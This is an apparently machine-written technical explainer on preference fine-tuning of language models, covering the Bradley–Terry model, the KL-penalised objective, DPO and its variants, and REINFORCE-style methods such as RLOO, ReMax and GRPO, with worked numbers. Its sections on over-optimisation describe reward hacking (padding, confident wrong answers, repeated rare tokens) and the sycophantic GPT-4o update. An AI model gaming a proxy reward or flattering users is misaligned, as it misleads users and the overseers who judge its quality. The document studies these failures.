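# Preference-based fine-tuning of language models: DPO, REINFORCE and Nash learning, and why long training fails

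## What preference fine-tuning optimises

Preference-based fine-tuning methods adjust a language model after its initial training so that people choose its answers over the alternatives more often. The training data consists of comparisons in which a person, or a model trained on people's judgements, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these methods to shape qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone, tact or the right length for an answer.

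Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on a fixed set of comparisons. REINFORCE-style policy gradients have the model write new answers and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Nash learning trains the model to write answers that are preferred to other answers, including its own. With all three methods, the model usually improves quickly at first, but tends to level off or get worse if training continues. Three things the methods share explain much of this pattern: the comparisons, the way of turning comparisons into a training signal, and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

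The idea is older than chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots by showing people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, in under an hour, without a hand-written formula for a good backflip. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained in three stages: imitating good answers, fitting a model of people's preferences, and optimising against that model.

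### Demonstrations, then comparisons

After pretraining, a language model simply continues the text it is given. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about Germany and Italy, as in an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In supervised fine-tuning, developers correct this by collecting prompts with good responses and training the model to predict each response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

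Preference fine-tuning uses two copies of the resulting model. One copy, the policy π, continues training. For any prompt x, it gives a probability distribution over possible responses y. The other copy stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref.

Demonstrations give the model something to imitate, but they don't show which of two passable answers is better or what to avoid. Comparisons provide this information, and people find them easier to give. Christiano and colleagues found that their raters were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests apologising, explaining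 and proposing a new date. The rejected response tells the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it.

Ouyang and colleagues gathered pairs quickly by asking labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, however, because two labellers agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

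A preference pair records who won and nothing else. Most methods therefore assume that each response has a hidden score r, and that a wider gap between two scores makes the win more likely. The usual form is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(y1 ≻ y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y1 ≻ y2 means that the judge prefers y1, and σ turns any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same prompt x, which the notation omits. If y1 scores 2.0 and y2 scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the model predicts that y1 wins 82% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, because the difference between two players' Elo points gives the odds of the game.

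Only the difference between the two responses' scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. The added constant can also differ between prompts, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt. A score of 3 for an answer to one prompt and 1 for an answer to another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers usually take the supervised model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number for the whole response. They then minimise, over all the pairs,

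loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example above, the loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose y1 and 1.70 if the labeller chose y2. The push on the two scores is about four and a half times as strong in the second case. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. When they shuffled all the pairs together, each response appeared in several pairs, and the model overfitted within a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt as a single unit fixed this. In a test that held out groups of labellers in turn, the reward models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of those of the held-out group, which is roughly as well as one labeller predicts another. These figures come mostly from comparisons involving the supervised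 model's responses, and optimisation moves the policy away from those.

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two responses together and outputs the probability that the first response is preferred, without scoring either one. It can learn from the same pairs as a reward model. A chat model instructed to pick the better of two answers can do the same task without special training.

Reward models and pairwise preference models differ in what they can represent. Zeng and colleagues note that giving each response a score implies that preferences are transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Bradley–Terry also fixes how often A wins. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A has to beat C 69% of the time. But a group's preferences may not be transitive. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C,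 A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A pairwise model can represent all three preferences, while the best-fitting reward model gives the responses equal scores and predicts that each wins half the time. The drawback of the pairwise model is that it values a response only relative to an opponent, and Nash learning starts from the problem of choosing that opponent.

### The objective and its exact solution

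With a reward model in hand, the obvious aim is to raise the policy's average reward. On its own this would drive the policy towards whatever text happens to score highest, however strange. The standard objective subtracts a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's:

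KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), summed over all responses y

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging log π(y) − log π_ref(y). The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat. A run's KL budget is the KL divergence it is allowed to reach, or the amount it actually reaches.

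Because the average runs over the policy's own responses, the penalty is heavy when the policy often produces text that the reference model almost never would, but light when the policy stops producing some kinds of text. It therefore limits odd text better than it preserves variety. It also doesn't preserve every skill. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on reading comprehension and on translation from French, and had to mix ordinary pretraining text back into the updates to reverse most of the drop.

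If the policy could be any distribution at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given prompt, the objective equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π = π*, so π* maximises the objective.

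A prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, where the reference model rarely gives C. At β = 1, the formula multiplies their reference probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 7.4 before rescaling. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981.

| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 70% | 40.0% | 0.4% |
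| Response B | 1 | 25% | 38.9% | 8.4% |
| Response C | 2 | 5% | 21.1% | 91.2% |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.91 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.25 | 2.54 |

The weaker penalty concentrates nearly all the probability on one response. It also gains less reward per nat of divergence. The first 0.25 nats raise the average reward by 0.46, while the next 2.3 nats add only 1.10.

Rewards enter the formula only as r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 may therefore keep the model much closer to the reference model with one reward model than with another. The formula also multiplies reference probabilities, so a response the reference model could never produce stays at zero probability. The formula can't be computed directly because Z is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size of Llama 3's, there are more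 than 10^510 different texts of 100 tokens. Policy-gradient methods instead approach the optimum by sampling, while DPO rearranges the formula so that Z cancels.

### PPO, the older standard

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for their last stage. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A value model predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The gap between the outcome and this prediction is the advantage, which determines whether an update raises or lowers the token's probability. PPO usually takes one to four update steps per batch and clips them, so that a token stops contributing until the next batch once its probability has moved past a set fraction, say 20%, in the intended direction. PPO keeps four models in memory (policy, reference model, reward model and value model) and trains two of them at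 once. Lambert adds that research has not settled how best to train a value model from a language model, and that dropping it saves a whole set of weights. People looked for simpler methods largely to avoid this complexity. REINFORCE-style methods drop the value model, and DPO in its basic form also drops the separate reward model and the sampling.

### When the score and the quality part

So far we have treated r as the true reward, meaning the quality people want. In practice r is a proxy reward, a learned score that stands for that quality. Suppose that response C in the table deserves 0 instead of 2, because it is long, assured and wrong, and the reward model overrates it. The average true reward is then 0.25 under the reference model, 0.39 at β = 1 and 0.08 at β = 0.25, while the average proxy reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81 to 1.91. The true reward improves at first because probability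 moves from A to B, then falls because probability moves from B to C.

This is over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. It occurred in the example even though the optimiser found the exact optimum both times. At a plateau, further training no longer improves true quality but does not yet harm it. The policy may be close to the optimum for its β, or it may have learned all it can from the preference data. The proxy reward can keep rising through both stages, so it is a poor guide to either.

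Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through features that do not make the response better. Padding and a confident tone are common examples, and Lambert also mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because of a quirk in the reward model. Hacking can begin long before quality peaks. In the example, C's share has already quadrupled at β = 1, where the policy is still better than the starting policy.

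In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chat model, using a reward that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model endorsed almost anything users told it, including one user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the offline benchmarks had looked good, users in the A/B tests had preferred the new version, and only some expert testers had felt that something was off.

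Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so its score improves on those but gets worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy scores well on new prompts too, because it has learned in general to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Scoring responses to held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore catch overfitting, but catching over-optimisation takes a different judge.

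The reward model's errors are often failures to generalise, so Lambert's conclusion that over-optimisation is a problem of measurement and not of generalisation is right about the policy but less so about the reward model. Christiano and colleagues saw such failures in the video game Pong when they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of the run. The reward model captured only part of the task, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced rallies that repeated the same moves endlessly. To fix this, they kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained, so that people also judged its new behaviour.

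## Training with direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* by rearranging the exact solution of the penalised objective. This gave a loss that a developer can minimise on a fixed set of preference pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

### From the optimum to a loss

The exact solution gives the best policy for a known reward:

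π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With preference pairs the situation is the reverse. Nobody knows the reward, but a language model's probability for any given response is easy to compute. So we solve the formula for the reward, by taking logarithms and multiplying by β:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

We can check this against the earlier table of three responses. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives response C a probability of 21.1%, compared with 5% under the reference model. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is 1.44 and log Z is 0.56, which add up to C's reward of 2.

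The formula still contains Z, which is no easier to compute than before. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and two responses to the same prompt share the same Z. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

r(y1) − r(y2) = β · log(π*(y1) / π_ref(y1)) − β · log(π*(y2) / π_ref(y2))

For responses C and B in the table, this gives 1.44 − 0.44 = 1, which is the true gap between their rewards.

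DPO now puts the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown optimum π*. The result is the implicit reward:

r̂(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

It is positive for responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference model and negative for those that have become less likely. Putting it into the reward-model loss from the previous section gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))

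This is ordinary reward-model training, except that the scores come from the language model's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this substitution loses no generality. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy, and exactly one reward in each such group has the form of an implicit reward.

DPO needs far fewer computing resources than PPO. It trains a single model and uses the reference model only to supply log-probabilities for responses already in the dataset. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computed these log-probabilities once, before the first update, and so needed no reference model during training. DPO also avoids the slow step of generating text from the policy during training. It minimises a loss over a fixed dataset, runs on the same code and hardware as supervised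 fine-tuning, and has fewer ways to become unstable than reinforcement learning.

DPO is less closely tied to the penalised objective than its derivation suggests. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution. No term in the loss measures the divergence during training. In an extreme example from Zeng and colleagues, the reference model splits its probability evenly between y1 and y2 and never produces y3, and the dataset holds a single pair, in which y1 beat y2. Any policy that gives y2 zero probability and y1 some probability minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives 90% to y3. Under the penalised objective, any probability on y3 would make the penalty infinite.

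### What one update does

Each training step moves the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single pair, that direction is

β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Here ∇log π(y) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the log-probability of y fastest, so the bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The σ factor scales this push. It equals the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response wins, so it is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

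| r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) | Change in log-odds from the reference, at β = 0.1 | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 nats | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 20 nats | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At β = 0.1 the weight fades slowly. It falls to 0.12 only when the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of nearly 500 million. Small changes per token can add up to this factor, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If both responses have 200 tokens, it is enough for the average log-probability per token to rise by 0.05 nats in the chosen response and fall by 0.05 nats in the rejected one.

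Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a cruder method that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, but omits DPO's weight on each pair. On summarisation, the model trained this way produced long runs of the word "when". A log-probability has no lower bound, and without the weight, training keeps pushing down the rejected response even after the model clearly prefers the chosen one.

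This example follows one pair through an update, using the same three responses and reference model as before and a labeller who prefers B to A. The toy policy has one adjustable number per response, its logit. It turns the three logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. This is true of every pair at the first step, whatever the responses. With β = 0.1, the update direction is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for B's logit and −0.05 for A's. A learning rate of 10 turns this into steps of 0.5. (Real runs use rates around a millionth, but they move billions of weights at once.)

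| | Response A (rejected) | Response B (chosen) | Response C (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Probability before | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Probability after | 47.9% | 46.5% | 5.6% |
| Implicit reward after | −0.038 | 0.062 | 0.012 |

The margin between B and A is now 0.10, the loss has dropped to 0.644, and the next update on this pair will have a weight of 0.475. C has gained a little probability, even though it wasn't in the comparison, because A lost more than B gained. In a real network all responses share the same parameters, so the side effects are larger and harder to predict. The probability of the chosen response can even fall while the loss improves, a side effect called likelihood displacement.

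### Setting up a run

A DPO run starts from a supervised checkpoint. Developers copy it, train one copy and freeze the other as the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) and *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) both use this setup. The checkpoint should already give reasonable probability to the kind of text in the pairs. Raheja and Pochhi note that the implicit reward is badly calibrated where the reference probability is very small, because the reward is the logarithm of a ratio with that probability as its denominator. Rafailov and colleagues faced this problem with a dialogue dataset whose responses came from an unknown model, so they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses and used the result as both starting point and reference.

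The standard way to build preference pairs is to sample two responses per prompt from the reference model and have people label which is better. This keeps the data close to what the policy will generate, but it is expensive, so many developers reuse existing datasets or have models produce both the responses and the preference labels.

Delta learning, a recent and inexpensive recipe, is based on the idea that the quality gap between the two responses matters more than how good either one is. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) pairs a reasoning trace from Qwen3-32B with one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, so nobody has to judge the responses. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) labels responses as chosen or rejected strictly by the parameter count of the model that wrote them.

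A policy trained on delta-learning pairs, which label a large model's answer as better than a small model's, learns whatever separates the two models, wanted or not. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes this sort of high-contrast data, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists what the dataset contains: 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs for which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from a pool of 23 models' answers, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with what the user says, more than doubled in the DPO stage. The rate rose less after training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, so at least part of the effect came from how the pairs were made.

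β then sets how far the policy may move to fit a given preference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, without much tuning, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) still treats 0.1 as the standard choice. Too small a value can wreck the model. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained at β = 0.05 ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself, and the researchers raised β to 0.2 for that run. Their learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, though, twenty times the usual one, so I would not read this as a verdict on β = 0.05 in general.

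Values of β also don't carry over between versions of the loss. Some developers divide each log-ratio by the length of the response, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* uses β = 5 with this version. This is the same as multiplying the undivided log-ratio by 0.1 for a response of 50 tokens and by 0.01 for one of 500 tokens.

DPO uses a far lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues warmed it up to 1 × 10⁻⁶ over 150 steps, with 64 pairs per update. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* uses a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the supervised stage and searches only 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the preference stage. A low rate makes sense because a supervised loss ties the model to particular texts, whereas the DPO loss constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, so large steps can do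 damage that the loss doesn't penalise. Low rates can also require other changes to training. Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, was less accurate after plain DPO than at the supervised checkpoint. DPO helped once the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between sub-networks, which they had tuned for much higher learning rates.

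β and the learning rate have to be tuned together. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a grid of both settings. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting stood 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the supervised checkpoint was only 176 points, and the worst settings fell below that checkpoint. Settings travelled badly, too. The best choice for the 1.7-billion model was the worst of the nine shared settings for the 4-billion one, and at the two largest sizes the best choice for one preference dataset was the worst for another.

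Picking the run with the lowest loss on held-out pairs did little better than chance, landing on average about halfway between the best and the worst setting. Comparing runs on chat benchmarks after about 30% of training worked much better, which is probably the most useful finding for anyone with a limited budget. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one random seed, so small differences within the grid may be noise, but a spread of 295 points is hard to explain as noise.

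Most developers make a single pass over the preference pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained every DPO model for exactly one epoch, and in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss generally came from the first epoch. On a second pass, the policy sees pairs it has already been trained to separate, and it can widen the margins between chosen and rejected responses without learning anything new about what people prefer.

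### When one response always wins

Suppose 80% of labellers prefer B to A. The DPO loss, averaged over their labels, is lowest when the margin between the implicit rewards is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Above that margin, the gradient from the labels favouring A outweighs the gradient from the rest and reduces the margin. At the minimum, the policy's odds of B against A are four times the reference model's if β = 1, and about a million times if β = 0.1. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

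Suppose every label favours B over A. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it, and the optimal policy never writes A, whether β is 0.01 or 100. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the labels for each pair are automatically unanimous. Even with three labellers and a true preference of 80% for B, all three choose B about half the time.

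On this account, PPO suffers less because its reward model is a network that fits the preference data imperfectly. The network scores the better response higher by only a finite amount, even where an infinite gap would fit the data best, so the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. DPO trains no separate reward model and so loses this accidental restraint.

Their reply, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, on which a rise in the win probability from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as one from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the win probability itself, minus a KL penalty with strength τ. A win probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always matters. Writing h for the change in the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one,

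h = log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

the loss for a pair becomes

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

At τ = 0.1 the target is a gap of 5 nats, which makes the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one 148 times as high as under the reference model. If a pair's gap exceeds the target, the loss shrinks it. At a gap of 5 nats, DPO with β = 0.1 would still push the pair apart with a weight of 0.38, three quarters of the initial weight.

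Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three responses and one comparison for each pair, in which *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on *a* at every regularisation strength τ they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference model when τ was large.

The objection is right about where the DPO loss leads, but a language model seldom gets there. It makes one pass over the data at a very small learning rate, and because the same weights produce all its responses, it can't fit each pair separately. In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy moves, along with β, which helps explain why Mahadik and colleagues found these settings so hard to separate. IPO makes the regularisation strength control that distance again, but the IPO paper tested the method only on toy problems.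 *GAW-PO* (2026) found no recipe for language models in that paper and borrowed DPO's value of 0.1 for τ. Anyone who does the same should first check how their code defines the loss, because Raheja and Pochhi write it with a target of 1 for β · h, which at 0.1 makes the target for h 10 nats instead of the IPO paper's 5.

### Variants that change the mechanism

SimPO drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. The chosen response also has to lead by a set margin γ before the loss counts the pair as won:

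loss = −log σ(β · log π(chosen)/|chosen| − β · log π(rejected)/|rejected| − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Dividing by length addresses a weakness of the plain DPO loss. A long response has more tokens over which to build up a log-ratio, so length itself can help to widen the margin. Length-normalised DPO makes the same correction but keeps the reference model. Without a reference model, SimPO saves memory, but nothing in the loss refers to the starting policy any more. It also needs a second setting, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) is devoted to why β and γ are hard to choose. In *GAW-PO*, the model did not learn at all with SimPO's own learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, and the researchers had to double it.

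Other variants add a supervised term that directly raises the probability of a good response. The DPO loss does not do this because it depends only on differences between responses. ORPO adds a comparison of odds to the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, so it combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and needs no reference model. SLiC-HF, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* as a contemporary of DPO, pushes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses apart only until they differ by a margin δ. Its supervised term keeps the policy close to either the supervised dataset or the model's own best-ranked answers.

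### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, small even for 2023. In their cleanest experiment, they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, using pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier that served as the true reward. Across 22 runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier, so PPO's shortfall in that comparison came from the optimisation rather than the reward model.

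On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. They agreed with GPT-4 on 67% of those comparisons and with one another on 65%, so GPT-4 was an acceptable but noisy judge. When the same models summarised news articles without retraining, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

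The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence against PPO because it used a public PPO model, and the researchers found no prompt or temperature at which that model did better than the base Pythia-2.8B model from which they started their own training. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the chosen responses in the dataset, and it roughly matched the more compute-intensive method of sampling 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. In a later comparison cited by Zeng and colleagues, on the same family of dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO in 42% of cases and DPO in 30%, with the rest tied.

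DPO reached its best dialogue performance quickly, and its win rate then fell slightly as training continued. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this decline was reward over-optimisation but did not answer the question.

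## Training with REINFORCE-style policy gradients

In REINFORCE-style training, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then generates responses to the next batch, so the training data change during the run, unlike in basic DPO. Ronald Williams published the underlying algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992.

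### The gradient for a whole response

PPO treats each token as a separate decision. But the reward model gives a score only when the response is complete, so Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, treated the whole response as a single action. For one prompt, the average reward is then

E[R(y)] = Σ π(y) · R(y), summed over all responses y

Training needs the gradient of this average. If the rewards are fixed, only π(y) depends on the weights, so the gradient is Σ ∇π(y) · R(y). There are far too many possible responses to add up. However, the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy itself writes:

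∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y)]

We can estimate an average like this from a few sampled responses. The estimate weights the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is much like supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own responses, except that each response counts in proportion to its reward.

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so every token in the response gets the same multiplier. *PS-PPO* (2026) describes this as common practice in preference training, but adds that some tokens are more informative about the outcome than others. When an update makes a bad response less likely, it also lowers the probability of any good sentence in it, and training needs many samples to distinguish that sentence from the bad parts.

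### What a baseline does

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true gradient on average, but a single estimate can be far off. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. An equally good reward model might score them 10, 11 and 12, because only the differences matter. REINFORCE would then raise the probability of whichever response it sampled, including A, the worst of the three.

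The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, which leaves the advantage:

∇E[R(y)] = E[(R(y) − b) · ∇log π(y)]

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not bias the gradient estimate. The expected value of the subtracted term is b · E[∇log π(y)] = b · Σ ∇π(y), which is b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. This argument requires b to be independent of the sampled response (Cai, 2025, *One Framework to Rule Them All*).

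The table shows what one sample contributes to the gradient for A's logit when the rewards are 10, 11 and 12. The baseline is the average reward, 10.35.

| Sampled response | Probability | No baseline | Baseline of 10.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +3.000 | −0.105 |
| B | 25% | −7.700 | −0.455 |
| C | 5% | −8.400 | −1.155 |
| Average | | −0.245 | −0.245 |
| Standard deviation | | 4.96 | 0.26 |

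Both columns have the same average. Without the baseline, though, 70% of samples push A in the wrong direction, and a run would need about 370 times as many samples to estimate this gradient equally well.

Li and colleagues saw the problem in real runs. Within a single small batch, the rewards for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ranged from −14.25 to 7.25, partly because rewards vary across prompts. Training a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, without a baseline produced far larger gradients and a lower final reward than training it with one.

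Li and colleagues proved that, for a prompt with two possible responses, their baseline reduces variance whenever the better response has a probability of 50% or less. Once the better response dominates, the baseline can increase variance. They consider this acceptable because slower progress at that stage may protect against over-optimisation.

### Putting the KL penalty into the reward

So far R has stood for any reward. To optimise the penalised objective J, the usual method subtracts the penalty from each response's score:

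R(y) = r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The average of this reward over the policy's responses equals J. The reward now depends on the weights, but differentiating it adds only −β · E[∇log π(y)], which is zero for the same reason as before. Code can therefore treat the advantage as a constant. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) gives the resulting loss, which is the negative of the advantage times the response's log-probability, averaged over the batch. The code has to block gradients through the advantage when differentiating this loss.

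The subtracted term is the implicit reward from DPO, so the penalised reward is R(y) = r(y) − r̂(y). At the optimum of J, R(y) equals β · log Z for every response. In the example with β = 1, R(y) is 0.56 for responses A, B and C. No response is better than the baseline, so the average gradient update is zero.

### RLOO, ReMax, GRPO and REINFORCE++

Current methods differ mainly in how they choose the baseline and whether they rescale the advantage. The last column of the table gives the advantages for four responses to one prompt, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6.

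| Method | Baseline | Scaling | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Mean reward of the other responses to the prompt | None | −2.67, −1.33, 0, 4 |
| ReMax | Reward of the greedy response | None | −2, −1, 0, 3 if the greedy response scores 3 |
| GRPO | Mean reward of all the responses to the prompt | Divides by their standard deviation | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | Mean over the whole batch | Divides by the batch's standard deviation | −1.5, −1, −0.5, 1 if the batch has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 |

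**RLOO**, or leave-one-out REINFORCE, compares each response with the others. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the baseline for the last is the mean of the other three, so its advantage is 4. Lambert explains that leaving the response out makes the baseline independent of it, which keeps the gradient unbiased. The practical gain is small. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that RLOO's advantages are the ordinary deviations from the group mean multiplied by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of responses. With four responses the factor is 4/3, and changing the learning rate can compensate for it.

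With two responses, the RLOO update for a prompt is

½ · (R(y1) − R(y2)) · [∇log π(y1) − ∇log π(y2)]

The bracket is the same as in the DPO update, but the weight is half the difference between the reward model's gap and the implicit reward gap. If the reward model scores y1 higher than y2 by 3, the update becomes zero when y1's implicit reward is also higher by 3, and it reverses if the implicit gap grows further. The DPO loss has no such stopping point for a pair whose labels all agree.

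**ReMax**, Li and colleagues' method, generates a second response by taking the most likely token at every step, and uses the reward of this greedy response as the baseline. The baseline doesn't depend on which response the policy sampled, so the gradient stays unbiased. However, ReMax uses the greedy response only to compute the baseline, whereas RLOO also trains on every response it generates.

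**GRPO**, or group relative policy optimisation, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which applied it to mathematics problems with a learned reward model. GRPO divides each reward's deviation from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87. Some software divides by k − 1 instead of k when computing the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39.

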